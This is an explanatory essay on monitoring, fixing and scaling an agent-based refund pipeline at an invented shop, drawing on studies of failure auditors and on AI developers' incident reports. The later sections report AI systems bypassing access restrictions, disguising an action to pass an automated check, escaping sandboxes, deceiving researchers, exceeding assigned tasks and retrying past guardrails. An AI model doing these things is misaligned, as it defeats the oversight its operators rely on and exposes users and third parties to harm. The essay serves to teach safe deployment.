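A judge that reads finished traces can find a wrong refund only after the shop has paid it. In *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to check a run while it is still in progress. At each step, the model reads the run so far and either lets it continue or raises an alarm that identifies the mistaken step and the agent responsible.

The researchers collected 2,272 runs by teams of agents working on coding, maths and web-research questions. Of these, 1,158 succeeded and 1,114 failed. The researchers created about two thirds of the failures artificially, by introducing a mistake into a successful run and keeping the result if the run then failed. For the natural failures, they had GPT-5.4 identify the step where the run went wrong.

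They used most of these runs to train a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B. They first trained it on pairs of partial runs, one ending just before the mistake and the other just after it, then trained it further with rewards for naming the right step and agent. The table compares it with general-purpose models on 169 good runs and 163 failed ones that were not used in its training.

| Auditor | False alarms on good runs | Exact step found in failed runs |
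|---|---|---|
| Trained auditor | 2.4% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 43.2% | 54.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59.8% | 47.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.8% | 38.0% |

The general-purpose models look bad partly because they could raise a false alarm at every step. If a model wrongly objects to 5% of steps, and its mistakes are independent, it will interrupt about 43% of good 11-step runs (1 − 0.95^11). The trained auditor raised only four false alarms, three of them in maths runs where an agent corrected itself a moment later.

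The auditor's overall score, which combines finding the exact step with avoiding wrong locations, was 66.4 out of 100. Together with the other figures, this implies that it raised an alarm at some point in about 129 of the 163 failed runs, or 79%.

Live failures may be harder to catch than artificial ones. The score was 77 for maths and 79 for coding, where most failures were artificial, but only 49 for web research, where most were natural. The tasks also differ in other ways, which may explain the gap instead. The scores also exclude natural failures for which GPT-5.4's repeated judgements did not settle on a cause, and a live pipeline would have some failures like these.

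Zhang and colleagues also tried the auditor on Who&When, a separate collection of failed runs. It found the right step 57.7% of the time, compared with 38.1% for GPT-4.1. But the percentages for different models can't all be fractions of the same number of runs, which suggests that each model's score covers only the runs in which it raised an alarm. If so, the result shows that the auditor's alarms were more precise, but not that it caught more failures.

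The researchers acknowledge that they did not test robots or open-ended scientific research. Their data also include no live business pipeline with customers and payments, and every run in their own collection used the same model.

If the invented shop got the same results with a failure rate of 1%, the auditor would raise about 395 correct alarms a month and about 1,170 false ones. Only about a quarter of its alarms would be right, whereas nearly all the alarms in the test came from failed runs. Zhang and colleagues advise against using alarms as hard kill switches. The shop could instead hold the refund until an employee has looked at it, so that a false alarm would only delay the refund. The auditor might catch the coat refund, because it can read both the email and the form, but it could not catch the toaster refund, because the discount is not in the trace.

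### Tracing a failure to its cause

Zhang and colleagues call a mistake "decisive" if it is the earliest one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The shop can test a suspected step by replaying the recorded run up to that point, correcting the step and letting the pipeline continue with mock tools. It should repeat the test several times. If the coat refund never happens when the intake agent leaves the order number blank, the agent's guess at the number was probably the decisive mistake.

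The decisive mistake is not always the best thing to fix. In the case of the duplicate refund after a phone call, the decision agent's mistake counts as decisive under the definition only because that agent runs before the payment agent. The better fix is in the payment software. *MAESTRO* describes another awkward case, in which one agent found the right answer and another kept rejecting it until the run timed out.

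The three automated judges that disagreed about causes in *MAESTRO* were all given the same final answers, correct answers and list of failure types. When one system replied that it could not answer because it lacked a suitable tool, one judge labelled the reply an empty answer and another labelled it a wrong fact. *MAESTRO* reports substantial disagreement of this kind but no overall agreement rate. It also warns that a judge without information about timeouts may count an endless loop as a success if the right answer appears somewhere in the text. The shop's judge should therefore see the error logs and the ledger check result as well as the agents' messages.

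An agent's explanation of its behaviour is weaker evidence than it seems. Reid and colleagues caution that an agent's written reasoning may not reflect the process that produced its action, and that agents sometimes do something different from what they just said they would do. The same caution applies to the answer an agent gives when asked afterwards why it acted.

The shop can check an explanation by changing the fact it relies on. If the decision agent writes that it approved a refund because the kettle arrived six days ago, a tester can change the delivery date to 90 days ago and run the step again. If the agent still approves the refund, the delivery date probably did not determine its decision. If it now refuses, the date matters, although other details may too.

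### Tired reviewers and private data

At five minutes each, the 543 flagged traces would take 45 hours to read, and the staff would find about one real failure an hour. People who see 11 false alarms for every real one may start to skim. Thoughtworks' *Harnessing the agent semantic reliability at scale* describes a hypothetical agent that sets an alert for slow payments without allowing for the time that banking and fraud checks take. Healthy payments set off the alert, so the engineers mute it and miss a real outage.

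The shop can reduce the load by running its cheap, exact checks first and putting the possible mistakes that would cost the most at the top of the reviewers' list. It can also test the reviewers the same way it tests its approvers, by mixing in some known failures. If they catch 16 of 20 in the first week and 11 of 20 in the fourth, the shop has a reason to shorten their shifts or flag fewer traces.

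Personal data in traces is another concern, because more people may read the traces during a pilot than would normally read a refund request. If the judge runs on another company's service, the shop is also sharing the data with that company. Removing names and addresses helps, but it can hide mistakes. If the software replaces every address with "ADDRESS", nobody can see that the pipeline sent one customer's details to another. Consistent stand-ins such as "Address A" and "Address B" would let readers tell the addresses apart.

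Deleting traces quickly protects customers, but a complaint may arrive weeks after the refund. The shop could delete the emails and messages after a month but keep the order number, the amount, the agents' versions and the result of each check for longer. Those details would be enough to investigate the toaster refund, but the coat refund would be much harder to explain without the original email.

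## Adjusting guardrails and deciding whether to expand

After the shop traces a mistake to its cause, it has to decide what to change and how much the pipeline should be allowed to do on its own. Suppose a smaller version of the coat refund happens during the canary release, when the pipeline can pay up to £50 without approval. A customer complains about a broken lamp but gives no order number. The intake agent enters his most recent order, a £45 scarf, and the payment agent refunds it.

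### From the first alarm to a new test

The employee who notices the scarf refund should pause the pipeline immediately, without waiting to find the cause. The payment software then rejects the pipeline's refunds, including those still in their 24-hour hold, and staff take over the open requests. If the shop pauses only the requests without an order number and the fault is wider, it will keep paying wrong refunds. Someone should also copy the traces, the agents' versions and the order records as they stood that day, because routine deletion could remove the evidence.

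Staff can then look for other affected customers by searching for forms whose order number doesn't appear in the customer's email. They can easily cancel any wrong refund that is still on hold. For those already paid, the shop has to decide whether recovering £45 is worth the trouble. The shop also still needs to answer the first customer about his lamp.

The shop can find the layer that failed by asking why the mistake happened, why no guardrail stopped it and why no test revealed it. The mistake happened because the intake agent guessed and the form made the guess look like a fact. The payment limit didn't stop it because it checks only the amount, and the tests didn't reveal it because each test customer had only one order. Replacing the intake agent's model might reduce the guessing, but it wouldn't change the form, the limit or the tests.

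An engineer can turn the incident into a permanent test, using the original email and a copy of the order records. The test passes if nobody refunds the scarf. The test set should also include valid requests that look similar, such as one from a customer with a single order who leaves out the order number, so that the shop notices if its fix blocks them.

The engineer should run the new test on the old version first. If the old version passes every time, the test doesn't reproduce the problem, and a pass after the fix doesn't show that the fix worked. If the old version fails in 3 runs out of 10, the fixed version needs enough runs to rule out luck. An unrepaired pipeline would pass five runs in a row 17% of the time (0.7^5) and ten in a row 3% of the time.

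After the fix passes, the shop replays its ordinary cases to check that nothing else has broken. It then returns the affected requests to a lower level of autonomy. For example, an employee might again have to approve requests without an order number, while other small refunds continue in the canary release. The shop also restarts its count of clean requests, because the pipeline has changed.

### What a rollback can restore

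If the unexpected behaviour began with a new version, the shop can also roll back by returning to the earlier version and, where possible, undoing what the new one did. Switching back is quick if the shop has saved each version's prompts, model, tools, permissions and limits together. According to AWS, a common mistake is to treat a prompt change as low-risk because no code has changed. As in a canary release, the shop should switch all three agents together.

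Requests in progress need separate handling because the old agents may not be able to process a form that the new ones have half completed. The simplest option is to give those requests to staff. The shop must also keep its current payment records. If it restores Monday's copy of the database on Tuesday evening, it will lose the record of Tuesday's refunds and the keys that identify them, and the old version may pay those refunds again.

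A rollback cannot recall money that has reached a customer's bank account. The shop can ask for it back, but the customer may refuse or may already have spent it. Similarly, if the pipeline emailed a customer instructions to throw away a lamp, a correction the next day may arrive after the bin collection.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how one of the company's models published a new technique on a public site, although its instructions were to share its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other people had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries in the same public contest cite it. Nobody seems to have been harmed, but if the model had published a confidential document, OpenAI could not have recalled that either.

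For payments and emails, a delay beforehand, such as the 24-hour hold on refunds, is therefore worth more than a fast rollback afterwards.

### The narrowest fix that works

The shop has several ways to prevent another scarf refund.

| Type of fix | What the shop would change | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Remove the intake agent's access to past orders | It can no longer help a customer who has only one order |
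| Validation | Have ordinary code stop any order number that the customer did not give, unless the account has only one order | It misses a wrong number that the customer typed |
| Approval | Have an employee check refunds where the agent supplied the order number | It takes time, and approvers overlook mistakes |
| Rate cap | Allow fewer refunds a day | It limits the total loss but does not prevent the mistake |
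| Monitor | Have a second model compare each email with its form | It raises false alarms and may share the agents' blind spots |
| Redesign | Mark every detail on the form as "from the customer" or "inferred" | Two agents change, so the shop has to test both again |
| Removal of an agent | Let one agent read the email and make the decision | An agent that reads strangers' emails now also approves refunds |

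Validation looks best here because it affects only requests without an order number and, as ordinary code, is easy to test. Removing an agent would make sense if the handover kept causing different problems, but it is a large change to make after one mistake.

Adding an instruction to the prompt after every incident can make an agent's workflow too scripted. In *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments*, Lorica (2026) separates limits on what an agent may do from limits on how it works through a problem. He cites Nick Ung of the taxi company Lyft, who warned that agents with overly scripted workflows may be unable to handle situations that developers did not foresee. Lyft sends sensitive cases involving fraud or safety to people but does not prescribe every step an agent takes. Lorica cautions that most published results of this kind come from vendors or the companies themselves.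 The distinction still suits the shop, which cares less about how the intake agent searches for an order than about whether a guess can lead to a payment.

### Fixes that cover only the known case

A fix should prevent the general type of mistake while blocking few legitimate requests. Suppose the shop only tells the intake agent never to guess an order number. The next customer gives the right number for an order of two lamps and writes that "the lamp" is broken. The agent enters the £45 lamp, but the £20 one broke. It has followed the new instruction and still passed on a guess as a fact. Having the agent mark inferred details on the form would cover both cases.

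Agents also look for another way to complete a task when a guardrail blocks the first. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how the company's coding agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automated check blocked the attempt. A team that had tested only whether the agent could misuse the internal drive would have missed this danger.

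Another difficulty is that the person who writes a fix has usually studied the incidents used to test it. If the shop has ten examples of guessed details, the engineer could write the fix from six and a colleague could test it on the other four.

Anthropic did something similar with the evaluator Apollo Research. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work and shared some of those that got past the check. Anthropic strengthened the check, mainly by giving it more information about the systems it was protecting. Apollo then tested it on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across the shared and unseen attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

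This is good evidence that the repair worked beyond the known examples, at least for artificial attacks like these. The 2% is also a reason the shop should replay cases that used to go well, because a test set made only of past failures would never reveal a new failure caused by a fix.

### How OpenAI paused and restored a model

OpenAI followed most of these steps in 2026, though with a single model rather than a pipeline. Its 20 July post describes a general-purpose model that was designed to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI allowed its own staff limited use of the model and monitored that use. The model behaved in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had missed.

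Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a technical restriction. This one often kept trying and sometimes got through. In one case, it followed the contest's general instructions instead of its own and got around restrictions on outside access to publish its technique. In another, an automated check blocked one of its actions, and the model disguised the action so it would pass. OpenAI concluded that approving actions one at a time was not enough, because a series of acceptable steps can lead to a result nobody would have approved.

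OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from the incidents. It had found that its models retained instructions less well during long runs, so it trained this model to retain them better. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole run as it progresses. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also gave users better tools for inspecting long runs.

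OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The model did not always attempt the same thing again, partly because of randomness and partly because OpenAI could not recreate every situation perfectly. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since.

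This is OpenAI's own account, and it omits how many runs took place, how many went wrong and how often the monitor interrupted good work. Several weeks without a serious incident could mean 50 runs or 50,000, so nobody outside the company can calculate an upper bound on the rate of serious incidents. OpenAI also writes that doing better on tests built from real incidents led to safer behaviour in use. That would be valuable evidence against the worry about narrow fixes, but the post gives no figures for it.

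The severity grades are open to question too. One of the "low-severity" actions was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop on the machine it was using, but it timed out before running. A reviewer who graded what the command would have done, rather than what happened, might well have chosen a higher grade.

### What followed at OpenAI

In the same month, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later reported that shortly before the break-in, agents had overloaded one of its internal servers. Its security team opened an incident on 5 July, blocked the known route, removed exposed passwords and keys, and later rebuilt the server. The rebuild also happened to erase a message board that the agents had improvised. Cybersecurity tests then resumed, although the larger problem was that agents could communicate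 and reach the internet in ways OpenAI had not intended, and nobody yet understood what this meant for containment.

In August, OpenAI announced that it was pausing part of the training of its latest models intended for release for two weeks. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. It kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs, much as the shop would move requests back to an earlier stage.

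In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. According to a statement in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, the agents found previously unknown flaws and escaped from sandboxes. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, after an 11-day pause.

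Outside evaluators have confirmed only part of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found several further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

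OpenAI also stopped a release in late September, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, which draws on Reuters, adds that the model avoided tasks less than before. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it still fell short on staying within its authority and telling users what it had done. The decision is a good example of a veto, because improvement on one measure did not make up for failure on another.

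The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The day before, OpenAI had announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. Their findings should be more informative than another post by the company if they include failure rates.

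### The cost of blocking too much

OpenAI described the first version of its July safeguards as deliberately conservative, and it has since tried to reduce unnecessary interruptions. Even short interruptions can be expensive. A guardrail that stops 2% of 50,000 valid requests a month creates 1,000 reviews. At five minutes each, they take 83 hours, or about half of one employee's working month. If an hour of staff time costs the shop £15, the reviews cost £1,250. To cover that cost, the guardrail would have to prevent at least 32 wrong refunds of £40 each month.

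People may also switch off a guardrail that constantly interrupts them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users to approve each command or file change. Anthropic reports that users approved 97% of these requests and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks turned off.

*How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes Anthropic's alternative, "auto mode", in which a language model decides whether an action may go ahead. Harmless actions, such as reading a file, pass without a check. Riskier ones get a quick yes-or-no check that errs towards blocking. If that check flags the action, a slower second check reasons about it and makes the final decision. Both checks see the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade them to approve an action.

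One mistake Anthropic designed this system to stop closely resembles the scarf refund. A user asked an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computer system, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although that job could have belonged to somebody else.

Anthropic measured the rates of wrong blocks on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, and of misses on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The last three rows of the table apply those rates to the invented shop, assuming that 250 of its 50,000 monthly requests would lead to bad refunds.

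| | Quick check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Sound actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Unwanted actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Sound requests stopped at the shop | 4,229 | 199 |
| Staff time at five minutes each | 352 hours | 17 hours |
| Bad refunds missed | About 17 | About 43 |

The second check would save the shop about 336 hours but let through 26 more bad refunds, which would cost £1,040 at £40 each. That is a good trade for small refunds, but it could be a terrible one if the missed actions sent customers' addresses to strangers, so the shop should not use the same setting for both kinds of action.

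The miss rate is also very uncertain because it is based on only 52 cases. Its 95% interval is roughly 8% to 30%. Anthropic describes auto mode as better than no checks, but not a substitute for careful human review when the stakes are high.

These rates are per action, and a refund involves several. If the system checked five actions per refund and its mistakes were independent, a 0.4% error rate would stop about 2% of sound requests (1 − 0.996^5), which would bring the shop back to 1,000 reviews a month.

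A wrong block does less damage in Claude Code because a person doesn't have to step in right away. The agent learns why the check blocked its action and usually finds another way. A person takes over only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The shop could similarly let a blocked intake agent ask the customer for the order number, and involve staff only if that fails.

Retries also give an agent more chances to get past the check. If each unwanted attempt has a 17% chance of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, at least one of three will succeed 43% of the time (1 − 0.83^3). The shop should therefore allow retries when information is missing, but not when a rule that protects money or personal data has blocked an action.

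### Whether a person would do better

An obvious objection is that the shop should leave difficult decisions to people. Anthropic tested this in a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through, the researchers replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command that would not actually run.

The testers rejected the dangerous commands only 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. The testers also became less attentive, catching about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

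The testers would also have added little as a second check. Auto mode missed 116 of the commands, and the testers caught only six of those, so using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The company was promoting auto mode when it published these figures, and the testers had no project of their own to protect. An employee who approves 17 refunds a day under a clear policy may be much more careful than they were. Anthropic's comparison of real sessions also favours auto mode, but it is weak evidence because users chose their own mode and a model did the grading. Among sessions flagged by its safety system, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The shop should measure how well its own approvers perform before it relies on them as the fix for a serious failure.

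### Expand, hold or withdraw

At the end of the canary release, the shop has to decide whether the pipeline should handle more requests. It can calculate how much the failures might cost and compare the result with a limit that it set beforehand:

highest likely cost = upper bound on the failure rate × monthly requests × cost per failure

Suppose the shop wants to go from 2,500 requests a month to 45,000. Each wrong refund costs £60 (£40 in money and £20 in staff time), and the shop will accept up to £10,000 a month. It plans to judge the results after one month and, if necessary, again after two. It therefore uses a 97.5% upper bound each time, which keeps the chance of passing a pipeline that would exceed the limit to at most 5%.

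The shop also will not expand a pipeline that has caused serious, irreversible harm, regardless of the calculation. The table shows three possible results after one month.

| Wrong refunds in 2,500 requests | Upper bound | Failures in 45,000 requests | Highest likely cost | Irreversible harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.29% | 130 | £7,800 | None | Expand |
| 5 | 0.47% | 210 | £12,600 | None | Hold |
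| 1 | 0.22% | 100 | £6,000 | One customer's new address sent to her former partner | Withdraw |

With two wrong refunds, even a pessimistic estimate is within the limit, so the shop can expand. It should keep requiring approval for refunds above £50, which this canary release excluded, until it has tested them in a separate canary release.

Five wrong refunds are harder to judge. If the true failure rate matched the observed 0.2%, failures would cost £5,400 a month, well within the £10,000 limit. However, a pipeline whose failures would cost £10,000 a month still has about a 10% chance of making five or fewer mistakes in the pilot. The shop therefore runs the pipeline unchanged for another month, again with 2,500 requests. If five more refunds go wrong, the total is ten failures in 5,000 requests, which puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 0.37%. The highest likely cost falls to about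 £9,900 a month, and the shop can expand.

The pipeline with one wrong refund has the best financial result, but it also made a disclosure that put a customer in danger. Counting that disclosure in the formula as one more £60 failure would hide the danger. Keeping the pilot at its current size would expose another 2,500 customers a month to the same fault, so the shop cancels the agents' access keys and gives the work back to its staff. If the shop uses the pipeline again, it starts again in the sandbox.

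A permanent ban after one such event might be too strict, because employees also send emails to the wrong person. The shop should compare the pipeline's error rate with theirs if it can. The veto cannot establish that disclosures are rare, because a month without any in the canary release would not rule out about 54 a month among 45,000 requests. Ordinary code has to prevent most disclosures, for example by removing other people's addresses from every outgoing email.

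Anthropic has a comparable veto in auto mode. It designed the check never to approve certain actions, such as sending code or passwords to an outside service. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

### Pilots that drag on and pilots that end early

A manager could reasonably complain that "hold" is an excuse for never deciding. TechTarget's *AI demos are not enterprise deployment plans* calls this "pilot purgatory" and attributes it to companies asking too late who will own the work, which systems the agent will touch and what happens when it is wrong. Lorica reports that only 12% of AI proofs of concept at the consultancy Wood Mackenzie came into wide use. Some of the others may have deserved to end, so the figure doesn't show that the company was too cautious.

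Cautious statistics cause some delay. A pipeline with a true failure rate of 0.15% would cost the shop about £4,050 a month, less than half its limit. But to pass after one month, it could make no more than three wrong refunds, and the chance of that is only 48%. The chance that it passes by the end of the second month is at least 86%. The planned second look is therefore useful, but if the pilot continues into a fifth or sixth month, it is probably because nobody wants to make the decision.

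If full use would save £30,000 a month in staff time, each month of delay also costs the shop that amount, while the failures it avoids would probably cost no more than £12,600. On those figures, its £10,000 limit may be too low. The shop should reconsider the limit before the next pilot, however, since changing it after seeing the results would defeat its purpose. The calculation also leaves out what failures cost customers, such as money they never get back.

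Others worry that companies stop testing too soon because they want to beat their competitors. AI developers certainly face that pressure. Bloomberg notes that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra while raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and days before its rival Anthropic was due to go public. But OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its own developer conference, when a new model would have been useful publicity. Competitive pressure therefore does not always determine when a model is released, and the public evidence cannot show how often it does.

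Where harm is irreversible, ending the pilot too early is a more serious mistake for the shop than delaying, which mostly costs money. The shop can limit both risks by setting a decision date and stating what happens if nobody decides by then. For example, the pipeline's permission to pay without approval could expire on 30 June unless a manager renews it. That manager should not be the person who promised the savings.

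An organisation can also choose to stay at the approval stage. According to Lorica, DBS Bank uses chains of 70 to 80 specialised agents to help prepare credit memos, and people remain responsible for the final analysis. The shop could likewise have employees keep approving refunds above £50 and close the pilot, as long as it budgets for their time.
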